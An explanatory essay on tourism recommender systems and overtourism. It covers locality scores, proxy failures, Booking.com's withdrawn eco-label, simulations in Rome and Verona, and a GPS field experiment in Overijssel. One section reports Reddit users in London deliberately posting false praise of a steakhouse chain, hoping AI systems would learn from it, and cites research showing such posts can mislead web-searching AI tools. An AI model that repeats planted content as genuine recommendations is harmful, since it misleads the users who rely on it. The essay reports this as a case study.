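In *Sustainable Tourism through Locality-Aware Recommendations* (2026), Çelik, Banerjee and Wörndl used Yelp reviews to estimate how "local" each restaurant in Philadelphia is, a measure closer to residents' lives. Someone who wrote nine of their ten reviews in the city counts as 0.9 local. A restaurant's locality is the average score of everyone who reviewed it.

An average over two or three people is unreliable, so the researchers pull it towards the average for all the city's restaurants:

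adjusted locality = (m × p + 5 × c) / (m + 5)

Here m is the number of reviewers, p is their average and c is the city's average. If c is 0.8, a restaurant with two completely local reviewers gets 0.86, and one with a hundred such reviewers gets 0.99. A further step turns this score into a feature that is positive for restaurants more local than the city's average.

They then added locality to a simple ranking by popularity and distance. In the original ranking, only 4 per cent of the restaurants in people's top ten were more local than average. Giving locality a weight of 0.2 raised that share to 50 per cent but reduced accuracy in predicting people's later reviews by 27 per cent. Locality was almost uncorrelated with popularity, so it provides information that the city-trip score lacks.

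However, the measure misses residents who never post reviews. The dataset also covers only certain metropolitan areas, so a visitor whose other reviews are all from cities outside it would look like a complete local.

A more serious problem is that residents who eat at a restaurant may not want tourists there. At a weight of 0.4, 99 per cent of the recommended restaurants were more local than average, but only 0.55 per cent of the city's restaurants appeared in anyone's top ten, compared with 1.9 per cent before. If tourists followed these lists, they would crowd into a few places that residents like. Çelik and colleagues warn against such high weights and prefer 0.2.

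### Surveys, counts, rents and habitats

Cities have other sources of data about people who leave no clicks. The update times below are rough and vary from city to city.

| Measure | Whom it represents | Updates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and searches | People who visit or plan to | Daily, though old reviews still count | How full the place is |
| Venue locality | Reviewers who are active in the city | With each new set of reviews | Residents who post nothing |
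| Resident survey | Residents who answer | Every year or two | People who have already moved away |
| Crowd count | Everyone present | Every few minutes | Whether anyone minds |
| Rents | People looking for a home | Monthly or yearly | Noise, and the cause of a rise |
| Ecological carrying capacity | The habitat or species studied | Every few years | Damage that nobody studied |

Crowd counts are the quickest of these, but a crowd isn't always harmful. A thousand people at a village festival may all be having a good time. By contrast, Fortune (2024) describes Cloudland Road, a one-lane dirt road in Vermont that draws visitors in autumn, where the head of a neighbouring town's chamber of commerce warned that two parked cars could block an ambulance or fire engine. Somebody would have to set that limit before a camera's car count could show that the road was too crowded.

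Surveys are the best source on harms such as noise or the loss of a neighbourhood, because residents can report them directly. But surveys can give a false impression of improvement. Suppose 40 of an old quarter's 100 residents are unhappy with tourism. If 20 of the unhappy residents move away and their homes become holiday flats, the share of unhappy residents falls from 40 to 25 per cent, although nobody's life in the quarter has improved.

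Rents reflect some of what these surveys miss, because they affect people who would like to live in the quarter, but they respond slowly and change for many reasons. A recommender that deducted points whenever rents rose might penalise a district where a new university had pushed them up.

Ecological carrying capacity is the amount of use that a site can take without unacceptable damage. Biologists can measure how trampling affects a dune, but people have to decide how much damage to accept. A beach may also have several limits, such as one for bathers on the sand and a lower one for boats that anchor over seagrass.

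Lyu and Yang (2025), in *Overtourism to Equilibrium*, simulate tourism in Juneau, Alaska, and in Iceland, with economic, environmental and social objectives. They also test which assumptions affect the results most, which could show a city what to measure first. Their model runs in yearly steps, which suits decisions about next year's limits, but an app that recommends a beach for tomorrow needs more frequent data.

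A city could combine a yearly survey with daily counts. It could ask residents how full the main square has to be before they avoid it, then use the counts to keep visitor numbers below that level.

### What happens when a system optimises the proxy

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. A recommender can have the same problem even if nobody cheats, because it selects the places with the best scores, and some of those scores are good only because of errors.

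Suppose a place's measured harm is its true harm plus a random error, and both follow bell curves and are independent. Write V for the variance of each, a measure of how widely it varies. Then

expected true harm = average + (measured harm − average) × V(harm) / (V(harm) + V(error))

If the errors vary as much as the true harm, the fraction is one half. A city that appears 20 points less harmful than average is then expected to be only 10 points less harmful. The adjustment by Çelik and colleagues corrects for this kind of error in restaurants with few reviewers. It cannot correct for residents who never post, because more reviews from other people would still leave them out.

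Recommendations can also change how well a proxy tracks its goal. For example, an old town might have 20,000 reviews and a fishing village 200. A system that treats reviews as a sign of crowding sends the village 300 extra visitors a day for 100 days. If one in a hundred of them writes a review, the village ends the season with 500. With one-fortieth of the old town's reviews, it still looks much less crowded, although its only street may have been full since the first week.

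The number of people in the street would be a better proxy for harm, but even that could become less accurate if, for example, visitors started to come at night.

### The green leaves on Booking.com

Eco-labels add another difficulty because businesses can change what they do to earn them. Booking.com started its Travel Sustainable programme in 2021, according to Skift (2024). Sustainable Hotel News' *Booking.com drops Travel Sustainable programme to focus on third-party certification* reports that properties could qualify if their combined practices met an "impact threshold for their destination". In 2022 the company expanded the programme to three levels. Travellers saw a level and one or more green leaves beside each participating property.

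Booking.com took the programme offline worldwide on 25 March 2024, after talks with the Dutch consumer regulator. In its statement on the case, ACM (the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets) raised four objections:

- The name and the leaves implied that travelling to and staying at these properties was sustainable, which was incorrect.
- Properties outside the programme could look as if they made no effort at all.
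- Booking.com did not explain clearly enough how it arrived at the scores.
- Some of the listed measures brought no significant benefit. Hotels got credit for eliminating single-use plastic, which EU law already prohibited.

The last objection shows most clearly how the proxy failed, because a hotel could get credit for doing no more than the law required of its competitors. The second objection matters for ranking. A small guesthouse might use very little water and energy but never fill in the forms, and it would drop down the list if a recommender gave labelled hotels a bonus.

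ACM's case concerned misleading claims to consumers, not the use of the badge in ranking. The regulator checked the claims but did not measure the hotels' impact, so the case is not evidence that hotels with leaves did more damage than others. According to ShortTermRentalz, Booking.com explained that it was moving towards third-party certification ahead of new regulations. ACM welcomed that plan.

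Outside certifiers can check whether a hotel does what it claims. Their checks help residents less, because most of what a hotel's owner can improve, such as heating or waste, has little effect on the neighbours.

### Londoners praise a steakhouse

Some residents have deliberately added to the data. In October 2024, a user complained on Reddit's London forum that influencers had ruined Black Pig, a sandwich stall in Borough Market, and that the queue had twice been over 200 people long. According to Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google's AI*, commenters began recommending Angus Steakhouse instead, a chain with branches in the most touristy parts of London. At least five more threads of false praise followed within days. Some posters said they hoped AI systems would learn from the posts and send tourists there.

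The forum's moderators joined in. *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can't sleepwalk into a world* (Coffey, 2024) quotes their reply to people who had reported one post as spam. The moderators agreed that the chain was obviously the best in London and left the post up.

In *Annoyed Redditors tanking Google Search results illustrates perils of AI scrapers*, Harding found the joke threads in Google's top result for the best steak sandwich in London, but no AI-written summary for such searches at the time. There is no evidence that the threads changed where anyone ate. Coffey points out that the chain already relied on tourists, so a few more would be hard to notice.

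The technique can work. According to 404 Media, researchers at Cornell University found that users' posts can mislead AI tools that search the web.

A less certain case comes from Zandvoort, a Dutch seaside town. Tecnobits, a technology site, reports that residents of one neighbourhood sent false traffic alerts to Google Maps to keep visitors' cars away, and that the app treated the alerts as real. If so, visitors probably drove through other residents' streets instead.

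### Is there an honest way to say "please don't come"?

The original complaint about Black Pig was sincere, but it called the sandwich "Easily the best sandwich in London", which a system that learns from web text could easily take as a recommendation. A resident who complains honestly about a crowded place may therefore attract more people to it, while false praise for another place at least directs them elsewhere.

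*Hacks, Fakes, and Hot Takes* (Sanfilippo and Ocepek, 2025) describes an official Google Maps programme in which volunteers review places, correct opening hours and report fake reviews. Google received over a billion reviews in 2025, according to *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), which presents new defences against fake reviews and scams. These tools help customers and businesses. They aren't designed for a neighbour who agrees that a restaurant is excellent and its listed hours are correct, but wants fewer people to come.

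Better filters for unreliable content would remove some of the residents' influence without giving them another way to be heard. Bellogín and colleagues want future travel advisers to flag such content, including inflated claims about places that influencers promote. A good filter would have helped Black Pig's regulars before the queue formed, but it would also have caught the praise for Angus Steakhouse, which gave residents some influence over recommendations.

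Residents can sometimes act through their local government. The town in Vermont closed Cloudland Road to outsiders for three weeks in autumn 2024, for the second year in a row, and a crowdfunding appeal paid for sheriff's patrols. Tecnobits reports that a Barcelona bus route crowded with tourists disappeared from Google Maps. Measures like these are open and apply to everyone, but they take time and need the council's agreement.

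The London posts are weak evidence that people lie because they have no legitimate way to influence recommendations. Many of the posters were clearly enjoying the joke, and businesses write fake reviews even though they have plenty of official ways to promote themselves. But the posts show that some residents want to influence recommendations and that false praise was the easiest method they could find.

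A button for reporting an overcrowded street would give residents an honest alternative, but it would also attract false reports. A café could report its rival's street, and one angry neighbour could press the button every day. The platform could accept one report per household and compare the reports with crowd counts. The counts would show when a reported street was empty, but someone would still have to decide how many people make a busy street overcrowded.

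## Can the same recommendations benefit tourists and residents?

In the two-town example, every tourist sent to the valley lost something, because they all knew both places and preferred the old town. But real tourists know only part of a city. Someone with three days in Rome has heard of the Colosseum, but perhaps not of a quiet villa they would enjoy as much as another crowded square. An app that told them about the villa could please them and reduce crowding in the square.

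*Positive-Sum Impact of Multistakeholder Recommender Systems for Urban Tourism Promotion* (Merinov and Ricci, 2024) provides the best argument that the interests of tourists and residents need not conflict. In simulations based on visit logs from three cities, a single recommender could both raise tourists' utility and reduce visits to popular sights, which Merinov and Ricci call a positive-sum impact.

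### A villa the tourist has not heard of

The argument depends on the awareness set, the places that a tourist knows about and might therefore choose. In the framework that Ricci (2025), in *Trustworthy Recommender Systems for Social Good*, describes, simulated people know the popular options and some that closely match their tastes. A recommendation adds a place to the set. The tourist then chooses place k with probability

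P(k) = exp(β × uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(β × uⱼ)

where uₖ is the utility the tourist expects from place k, and the sum covers every place in the set. Airbnb's model turns scores into shares with the same kind of formula. Here β controls how consistently people choose what they like best. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose β is 1 and a tourist knows two places, a crowded square worth 2 and a quiet park worth 1. The tourist goes to the square 73 per cent of the time. The city also has three places the tourist hasn't heard of: a crowded fountain worth 3, a quiet villa worth 2 and a quiet chapel worth 0. The table shows the effect of recommending one of these three.

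| The app recommends | Chance of visiting a quiet place | Tourist's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 1.73 |
| The crowded fountain | 9% | 2.58 |
| The quiet villa | 58% | 1.84 |
| The quiet chapel | 33% | 1.58 |

Only the villa improves both figures. The chapel makes the tourist worse off because people in this model sometimes choose badly, and the app has added another bad option. A new place raises the tourist's average only if it is worth more than their average without it, which is 1.73 here. For both sides to gain, the city therefore needs places that are uncrowded, unknown to the tourist and better than the tourist's typical choice.

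To find such places, the recommender scores each place with the weighted sum described earlier, (1 − λ) × u + λ × v, where v is 1 for an uncrowded place and 0 for a crowded one. In this example, it recommends the fountain if λ is below one half and the villa if λ is above one half. At λ = 1, predicted interest no longer counts, so the villa and the chapel tie.

### From visit logs to simulated tourists

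A log of past visits cannot directly show what a new recommender would do, because the people in it were choosing under other influences. Ricci compares this to judging a new drug from the records of patients who may have been taking a different one. Merinov and Ricci therefore used the logs to build simulated tourists, in five steps:

1. They estimate what each tourist knows about the city and how much the tourist would like each sight.
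2. They calibrate the choice model without any recommendations, so that the simulated choices bring tourists about as much utility as the real choices in the log.
3. The recommender receives a few of the tourist's past visits, estimates the tourist's tastes from them, and lists the sights with the highest weighted scores.
4. The tourist chooses several places from the known and recommended ones. This choice depends on the tourist's own utility, which the recommender can only estimate.
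5. The researchers compare the results with those for the same tourists without recommendations.

In this simulation, a recommendation tells the tourist that a sight exists but does not make it more attractive. This makes the test fairly strict, because any gain has to come from better information and not from trust in the app.

The calibration can show that the model reproduces how people choose without recommendations, but not that they would respond to a recommendation as the formula predicts.

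### Gains in Rome, Florence and Istanbul

The team estimated tourists' tastes with four standard algorithms (WMF, BPR, NGCF and EASE) and tried many values of the weight λ. According to Ricci, both tourists and residents gained over a range of these values.

Ricci describes one setting for Rome that uses the EASE recommender and three past visits per tourist. With the weight λ at 0.38, tourists did as well as they would have done without recommendations, and uncrowded sights received 7 per cent more visits. This was the largest gain for the destination that did not harm tourists. At a lower weight, the destination neither gained nor lost, and tourists gained 7 per cent on average. Between these two weights, both tourists and the destination gained.

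The next table gives these average gains for all three cities. Each range covers the tourists' gain when the destination breaks even and the destination's gain when tourists break even.

| City | Same popularity scores for everyone | Three past visits per tourist | All recorded visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 7% | 7% | 9% |
| Florence | 2–3% | 2–3% | 2–5% |
| Istanbul | 4–7% | 4–7% | 5–14% |

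The first column is for a recommender without personalisation, which uses each sight's popularity instead of the tourist's predicted interest and still adds the bonus for uncrowded sights. With so little information about each tourist, personalisation hardly improved the result. A city could therefore get much of the benefit from a simple website that collects no data about its visitors. Personalisation helped more when the system had a longer history for each tourist, especially in Istanbul, but first-time visitors rarely have one.

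These gains are modest. If crowded sights in Rome received 60 of every 100 visits, a 7 per cent rise in the other 40 would take about three visits from the crowded sights, or just under 5 per cent of their total. If only one tourist in five used the app, the loss would be about 1 per cent.

Merinov and Ricci warn that giving unpopular sights too little or too much weight can harm the destination and the tourists. If the weight is too low, the app recommends more crowded sights, like the fountain in the example. If it is too high, the app mostly recommends places like the chapel, which tourists don't enjoy and mostly ignore. A city that had never run such a simulation could easily start with a weight outside the useful range.

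### The busiest sights can get busier

In Rome, most of the crowded central sights had fewer visits at λ = 0.38, but a few of the most popular had more. Ricci's explanation is that these sights are very attractive and well known, and that none of the less crowded places has a higher utility.

This explains why the top sights would keep their visitors, but does not fully explain why they would gain any. In the choice formula, adding a place to the set lowers the chance that a tourist chooses any other place in it. A famous sight can therefore gain visits only if the recommender shows it to people who would not otherwise have considered it. This can happen at λ = 0.38. If utilities ran from 0 to 1, a famous sight with a utility of 0.9 would score 0.56, and a quiet one would need a utility of at least 0.29 to beat it. A tourist who likes few of the quiet sights would therefore still be recommended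 some famous ones.

A policy can make residents' lives worse even if it cuts visits to the crowded sights as a group by 5 per cent. This would happen if only the most visited square were too crowded for the people who live there and the policy sent more tourists to it.

### Better than no recommendations, or better than today's?

The gains above are measured against tourists who receive no recommendations. Many tourists already use a booking site, a map or a chatbot designed to show them what they will like. In the example, such an app would recommend the fountain, for an average utility of 2.58. Recommending the villa instead would lower the tourist's utility by 0.73, but they would still be slightly better off than with no app.

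The conflict between tourists and residents therefore remains once a good recommender for tourists exists. An earlier simulation of an Italian village by Merinov and colleagues tested this case. Its tourists followed the suggested itinerary, and the baseline was an itinerary chosen purely for them. The simulation found a clear trade-off, and no weighting of their interests made both tourists and residents better off than the baseline.

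Both findings can be correct. A city that launches its first visitor app may be able to help everyone, but a platform that already serves tourists well would probably have to accept lower tourist satisfaction to help residents. If a platform serves tourists badly, for instance because popularity bias keeps good but little-known places out of its recommendations, a bonus for quiet sights could correct some of its mistakes.

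What people already know also influences the effects of recommendations outside tourism. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which a recommender based on item content made sales less concentrated, while one based on similar users made them more concentrated. The size of these effects depended on how well the recommendations matched what consumers already knew about.

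### Crowds that spoil a visit

Tourists in a small city may already know all the main sights and have little left to discover. But Ricci argues that people often underestimate how much crowding will spoil a visit, and go to a place even when they know it is full. If so, they might be happier at a quieter place that they know about but would not have chosen.

Merinov and Ricci (2025), in *Simulating the Impact of Recommendation Salience on Tourists Experienced Utility*, studied this case in Verona. Salience is the extra appeal that a place gains from being recommended, perhaps through a good description or a prominent position. Their choice model combines a sight's popularity, the tourist's interest in its topic, and the distance to it. A recommendation temporarily raises the popularity part. The model also distinguishes the utility that tourists expect when they choose from the utility that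 they experience when they get there:

expected utility = basic utility + δ, if the app recommends the place

experienced utility = basic utility − η, if the place is crowded

Tourists choose by the first formula, and the simulation uses the second to score their visits. Suppose a crowded church has a basic utility of 2 and a quiet one 1.5. With β = 1 and no recommendation, 38 per cent of tourists choose the quiet church. If the app recommends it with a salience δ of 1.5, 73 per cent do. When crowding lowers a visitor's experience by η = 1, the recommendation raises the average experience from 1.19 to 1.37. When crowding has no effect, the average falls from 1.81 to 1.63, because the recommendation leads some tourists to the church they enjoy less. The recommendation leaves the average unchanged when η = 0.5, the difference in basic utility between the churches.

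In a longer study of Verona and Brixen, a small town in the Italian Alps, the researchers compared three recommenders that gave everyone the same advice. One promoted popular sights, another promoted uncrowded ones, and the third picked at random. In one simulated visit to Verona, a tourist who had seen the Arena and the cathedral would have visited Juliet's House next, but the recommender that promoted uncrowded sights led them to the church of Sant'Anastasia instead.

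Ricci reports that in simulations of Verona, only the crowd-aware recommender reduced the harm that crowds did to tourists' visits. It helped more when its advice was more salient and when crowding detracted more from a visit. In Brixen, another small Italian city, neither it nor the popularity-based recommender reduced this harm, even though the researchers could make the simulated advice as persuasive as they liked. Both still improved visits there by leading simulated tourists, who sometimes choose badly on their own, to sights that suited them better.

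Persuading real tourists may be much harder. Ricci notes that recommenders influence people easily, but that changing behaviour in a chosen direction is difficult, and that showing people a more varied list does not necessarily lead to more varied choices. In an earlier shopping simulation, Hazrati and Ricci doubled the utility of every recommended item, and the simulated users chose one of the ten recommended items 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Because that figure results from the doubling, it is not evidence that tourists would follow recommendations as often. Field experiments, such as one in the Dutch province of Overijssel, are a better check.

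An app could draw tourists away from a famous church honestly, by warning that the queue is an hour long, or dishonestly, by making a dull church elsewhere sound wonderful. Ricci suggests reducing visits to the most popular sights by lowering the expected utility of crowded places. If tourists do underestimate crowds, an accurate warning would lower that expectation without misleading anyone. People seem to want such warnings. In a Japanese survey cited by Bellogín and colleagues, congestion prediction was among the functions that users expected from generative AI for travel.

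But accurate warnings require good forecasts. Ricci's slides include results from Migliorini and colleagues, who tried to predict visitor numbers at sights in Verona. A simple model that used only past visitor records had an average error of about 38 per cent. The error was 51 per cent for the sight with the fewest records, so forecasts may be least reliable for the quiet places that an app would recommend.

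### When the tourist's gain disappears

The two lines of work rely on opposite assumptions about what tourists know. In the first, tourists don't know many of the sights, and recommending a sight doesn't make it more appealing. In the salience study, tourists know every sight, and recommendations work only by making some more appealing. Real tourists are somewhere in between, and Ricci admits that it is hard to find out what they know. If the tourist in the example already knew the villa, recommending it without making it more appealing would change nothing for the tourist or residents.

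Tourists can also learn that a place exists without knowing how good it is. The choice formula gives a newly recommended villa the right utility straight away, as if the tourist had been there before. Bellogín and colleagues note that travellers struggle to foresee the trade-offs of choosing an unpopular place. Fewer people will go than the formula predicts if they are wary of unfamiliar names, while more will go and come back disappointed if they expect too much.

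The journey can also turn the tourist's gain into a loss. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define the value of an outing as its benefit minus the time and money spent getting there. Uncrowded sights are often further out. The villa is worth 2 and the tourist's average without it is 1.73, so extra travel that lowers the villa's value by 0.27 wipes out the gain. If the extra travel lowered it by 1 and the tourist overlooked this when choosing, their average would fall to 1.42.

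Uğurel and Yabe propose that a recommender should sometimes stay silent. Under one of their rules, it recommends a place only if the visit is likely enough to be worth the journey. Under another, it does so only if the expected regret is small:

regret = utility of the best available option − utility of the recommended one

This second rule would set a high bar for quiet places. The villa has a regret of 1 because the crowded fountain would have been better, even though the tourist has never heard of the fountain and the villa improves on their usual choice. Comparing the villa with what the tourist would otherwise have done seems fairer, but then the app needs a good estimate of what the tourist knows.

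### Is an uncrowded sight good for the neighbours?

These simulations do not measure residents' welfare. The destination's utility is the number of visits to sights listed as uncrowded. In *Towards Sustainable Recommendations in Urban Tourism*, Merinov (2024) states the underlying assumption that drawing visitors to less popular places will keep tourists healthily distributed across the city, easing congestion and supporting local businesses.

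Moving visitors to less crowded places is reasonable where crowding causes the harm. If a square is so full that ambulances can't get through, moving 100 people to a half-empty museum helps residents and does very little harm to the museum's neighbours. But a place may be uncrowded because it is a residential courtyard. The effect on residents depends on how much harm one more visitor does in each place. Suppose an extra visit does 0.1 units of harm in the square, which residents stopped using years ago, and 0.3 in the courtyard. Moving 100 visits from the square to the courtyard then raises the harm from those visits from 10 to 30, while the simulation records a gain of 100 visits for the destination.

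The list of uncrowded sights is also fixed during the simulation. A 7 per cent rise spread over many sights probably wouldn't overcrowd them, but a popular app might send most of its users to the same few. A real system would need to update its scores during the day, as the village simulation did.

The earlier calculation also assumes a fixed number of tourists. If better recommendations made Rome more enjoyable, more people might come or stay longer. Visits to crowded sights fell from 60 to about 57, so a 5 per cent increase in total visits would bring them back to about 60, with more visitors everywhere else. And since the recommendations cover sights and not lodgings, tourists who go to the villa instead of the square still sleep in the same holiday flats, so even a large success would do little for someone looking for a flat to rent.

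Some of this would be easy to test by changing v. A city could ask residents of each district whether they would welcome more visitors, and give the bonus only to sights in districts where most said yes. The museum would probably keep its bonus and the courtyard would lose it. With fewer places to recommend, the range of weights that benefits both tourists and residents might shrink or disappear, particularly in Florence, where the gains were already small.

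## Do tourists go elsewhere when the recommendations change?

The simulations of Rome and Verona use a formula for how tourists respond to an app, but real tourists can ignore its recommendations. The most detailed evidence on how real tourists respond comes from Overijssel, a province in the eastern Netherlands. In *Tell Me Where to Go*, Mitas, Badal and colleagues (2023) gave holidaymakers there different tips at random and tracked their phones. They found no earlier study that had varied tourist information in an experiment and then tracked where people went.

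Crowding in Overijssel is unusual because some of the busiest places are small. Giethoorn, a village of canals and thatched houses with about 2,800 inhabitants, is often full of tour boats, while the historic cities of Zwolle and Deventer could take more visitors. Blokzijl, a quiet village just as photogenic as Giethoorn, is only 15 minutes' drive away, as Mitas and Klijs (2025) point out in *Tourists go to the place they know*, but most tourists have never heard of it.

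### Two maps and two chats

Marketing Oost, the province's DMO, provided a database of about 400 attractions. From these it chose two sets of good ones, one in the busiest areas and one in less-visited areas. Some participants got their tips from a map in an app. Others got them in a WhatsApp conversation with Zoey, a service that combines AI with human staff. The researchers assigned people at random to four groups:

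- Popular map (71 people): the chosen attractions in busy areas appeared in colour and all others in grey.
- Quiet map (65 people): the chosen attractions in less-visited areas appeared in colour and all others in grey.
- Popular chat (61 people): Zoey favoured the chosen attractions in busy areas.
- Quiet chat (72 people): Zoey favoured the chosen attractions in less-visited areas.

Zoey sent suggestions every morning and answered questions. When several attractions were suitable, it gave priority to those in the chosen set, but everyone could still look up or ask about any attraction.

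All the participants had booked a stay at a holiday park in the spring or summer of 2021, and they could win back the cost of their accommodation in a lottery. Of the 269 who joined, 155 provided GPS data and 132 evaluated their holiday on its last day.

The researchers counted a GPS point as being at an attraction if it was within 20 metres of a museum, restaurant or monument, or within 100 metres of a larger site such as a park. They compared the groups using odds ratios. If a share p of a group's points is near certain attractions, the odds are p / (1 − p), and

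odds ratio = odds in the group / odds in the popular-map group

A ratio of 1 means no difference from the popular map. Mitas and colleagues chose this map as the baseline because many DMOs already offer one. The brackets show approximate 95 per cent ranges, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Group | At chosen busy-area attractions | At chosen less-visited attractions | In urban areas |
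|---|---|---|---|
| Popular map | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet map | 0.12 (0.03–0.5) | 1.80 (1.2–2.7) | 1.02 (0.6–1.7) |
| Popular chat | 0.40 (0.07–2.4) | 1.51 (0.98–2.3) | 0.47 (0.4–0.6) |
| Quiet chat | 0.30 (0.07–1.3) | 2.02 (1.3–3.2) | 0.15 (0.1–0.2) |

The tips changed where people went. Both quiet groups had about twice the odds of being near the less-visited attractions, and the quiet-map group had 88 per cent lower odds of being near the popular ones.

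These large relative changes affect a small part of people's movements. In the popular-map group, the odds of being near the chosen less-visited attractions were about 0.01, or roughly one GPS point in a hundred, so doubling them gives about two in a hundred. At the chosen popular attractions, the odds started below one in 200. People moved around most near their holiday parks, whatever tips they received.

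The estimate of 0.12 is also imprecise because the 800,000 GPS points came from only 155 people, and the many points recorded on one family's drive do not count as separate decisions. The statistical model allows for this, which is why the ranges are so wide.

### The chat was popular, but was it persuasive?

At the busy-area attractions, the effect is clear only for the map. Both chat groups had lower odds of visiting them than the popular-map group, but the ranges for both include no change. The two chat groups also barely differed from each other (0.40 and 0.30), although Zoey favoured busy areas for one and quiet areas for the other.

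In the same comparison at the less-visited attractions, quiet tips raised the odds by about a third among chat users (2.02 divided by 1.51), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people's own questions mattered more than the DMO's priorities. When a family asks Zoey for a vegetarian restaurant near the campsite, there is little room to promote anything else.

The odds ratios give little support to Mitas and colleagues' description of the chat as somewhat more effective than the map at redirecting tourists. The quiet chat did better than the quiet map at the less-visited attractions, but the difference is small compared with the ranges, and the map did better at the popular ones.

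### Fewer steps in the city

The results for cities are the oddest. Marketing Oost counted Zwolle and Deventer as less-visited areas, so its policy was meant to bring more people into cities. But the quiet map made no difference to movement in urban areas, while the quiet chat reduced it by about 85 per cent.

Yet the quiet-chat group's members together passed through 32 per cent of the province's urban area, compared with 27 per cent for the popular-map group and 22 per cent for each of the other two. Mitas and colleagues think this could help crowded cities, because the group moved less in urban areas but was more spread out. That might suit Amsterdam, but the DMO in Overijssel wanted more visitors in its cities, so less movement there looks more like a failure.

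Coverage is a weak measure of how widely tourists spread out, because it depends partly on how many people in a group the researchers could track. More people cover more streets. Across the whole province, the quiet-map group covered the least ground, 9 per cent against 14 to 17 per cent for the others, although it had the clearest drop at popular attractions.

The GPS data also record movement rather than time spent, so an afternoon inside a museum may produce fewer points than a walk past its door. Fewer points in Zwolle could therefore mean that people made fewer trips there, or that they sat down for longer during their trips. A point within 20 metres of a restaurant doesn't show that anybody ate there.

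### Who stayed in the study

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but 42 per cent of participants provided no GPS data and 51 per cent gave no final evaluation. If people who disliked the quiet tips were more likely to delete the tracking app, those who remained in the quiet groups would look more willing to follow advice than the original groups were.

About three quarters of the participants were women, most were on holiday with their families, and all had agreed to receive tourist information. Mitas and Klijs think the effects were probably somewhat stronger than they would be among tourists in general. The spring of 2021 was also cold and wet, and the pandemic had closed museums and restaurants. With less to do, people may have been more receptive to suggestions, although Mitas and Klijs say it isn't obvious how these conditions affected the results.

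Every group received tips. The ratio of 0.12 compares a map that promoted quiet places with one that promoted busy places, so part of the gap could come from the second map drawing people to busy places. This is the right comparison for a DMO that already promotes its most famous sights, but it probably overstates the effect for a DMO that promotes nothing and starts to recommend quiet places.

Zoey also had a commercial interest in the results. Rajneesh Badal, the paper's second author, is the company's chief executive, according to Fortune's *Amsterdam and Copenhagen are experimenting with hiding their cultural landmarks from tourists* (2024). The clearest drop at popular attractions came from the map, which is somewhat reassuring because the map competes with Zoey's product.

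### Did the quiet tips spoil anyone's holiday?

Holiday ratings were similar in all four groups:

| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Popular map | Quiet map | Popular chat | Quiet chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The holiday as a whole | 7.60 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 7.89 |
| Would recommend Overijssel | 8.18 | 8.44 | 8.63 | 8.46 |
| Would recommend the map or chat | 4.45 | 5.16 | 6.66 | 7.36 |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. People liked the chat much better than the map and reported using it much more. This matters to a DMO because, outside an experiment, a map can only redirect tourists who choose to open it.

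Mitas and colleagues conclude that their findings dispel the "persistent myth" that promoting only lesser-known attractions will ruin a holiday. The findings do rule out an effect that large, but not a smaller loss. The quiet map's average grade was 0.12 points higher than the popular map's, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points because each group had only about 33 final evaluations. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of nearly half a point to a gain of about 0.7 points.

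In the daily questionnaires, people reported slightly fewer negative emotions on days when they moved around more at the popular attractions, and slightly more on days when a larger share of their movement was at attractions that neither list promoted. The effects were tiny, and people's emotions may have influenced where they went rather than the reverse. Mitas and colleagues still advise DMOs to check the quality of whatever they recommend.

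### Copenhagen and Amsterdam

Badal told Fortune in August 2024 that he expected "relatively the same" outcomes when the team repeated the experiment in two crowded capitals. The team ran it that November and December, recruiting visitors through pop-ups on each city's official tourism website. The researchers again compared maps with Zoey, and famous sights with "hidden gems".

CELTH's *Guiding the Flow* (2025), a report by a Dutch tourism research centre and its partners, found that people in Copenhagen whose map showed hidden gems were 11.88 times as likely to explore the lesser-known areas as people whose map showed must-see sights. For Zoey users who were recommended hidden gems, the figure was 3.58. The patterns in Amsterdam were similar but not statistically significant. People who were recommended hidden gems, especially through Zoey, also moved around the must-see sights less, though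 this varied between the cities. Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups in either city.

A nearly twelvefold difference can be small in absolute terms. If people with the must-see map made 0.5 per cent of their movements in the lesser-known areas, 12 times that share would be only 6 per cent.

The Amsterdam result weakens the claim that the Overijssel result carries over to a big city with world-famous sights, where residents most need such tips to work. But the study was small and could easily have missed a real effect. It is also hard to attribute the result to the city itself, because the traditional source of information was a paper map in Amsterdam and a web map in Copenhagen.

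*Guiding the flow* (2025), the announcement by Breda University of Applied Sciences, reports the twelvefold figure for Copenhagen and the reduced movement around Amsterdam's busiest spots, but doesn't mention that the Amsterdam patterns for hidden gems were not significant. It then suggests that tourism can be managed sustainably without controversial entry fees. A clear result in one of two cities, from volunteers who were already reading the official tourism website, is not enough to support that.

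### Telling people where the crowds are

All these experiments changed which places people heard about. A destination could instead show them how full each place is and let them choose. Texel, a Dutch island, launched an app that does this during the pandemic, and Google Maps shows how busy many cafés and public spaces are.

Such information can backfire if everyone reacts to it at once. Suppose 700 people visited a harbour yesterday and 300 visited the dunes. Today the same 1,000 people check an app that shows yesterday's numbers, and half of the harbour's visitors switch to the dunes. The dunes now have 650 visitors and the harbour 350, so the crowd has only moved. If only half the people had seen the app, 175 would have switched, leaving 525 at the harbour and 475 at the dunes.

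*Congestion Information and Efficiency* studied this problem in a laboratory experiment. Giving everyone information made matters worse in the short run. In the long run, people adjusted, and informing some or all of them led to better results than informing nobody. This is encouraging for commuters, who face the same choice every morning, but a tourist who stays for three days may leave before learning that everyone else saw the same information. A forecast for the coming afternoon would help more than yesterday's numbers, but only if it accounted for how people would respond to it.

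Researchers in Germany have built much of what such a system needs. The guide *Digitales Besuchermanagement in Destinationen* explains how a destination can collect data on visitor numbers, forecast how full each place will be, and suggest alternatives through an AI-based recommender. In *Perception of Crowding*, Schmücker, Reif and Bergler (2023) analysed how crowded visitors to selected German destinations felt in the summer of 2022. Residents may still find a street unbearable when visitors are happy there.

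A destination could test whether its recommendations change tourists' plans by switching them on and off on randomly chosen days and counting everyone who turned up, including people who never opened the app. The count would also show whether the advice had just moved the crowd somewhere else. A forecast or a crowding survey cannot show whether anyone changed their plans.

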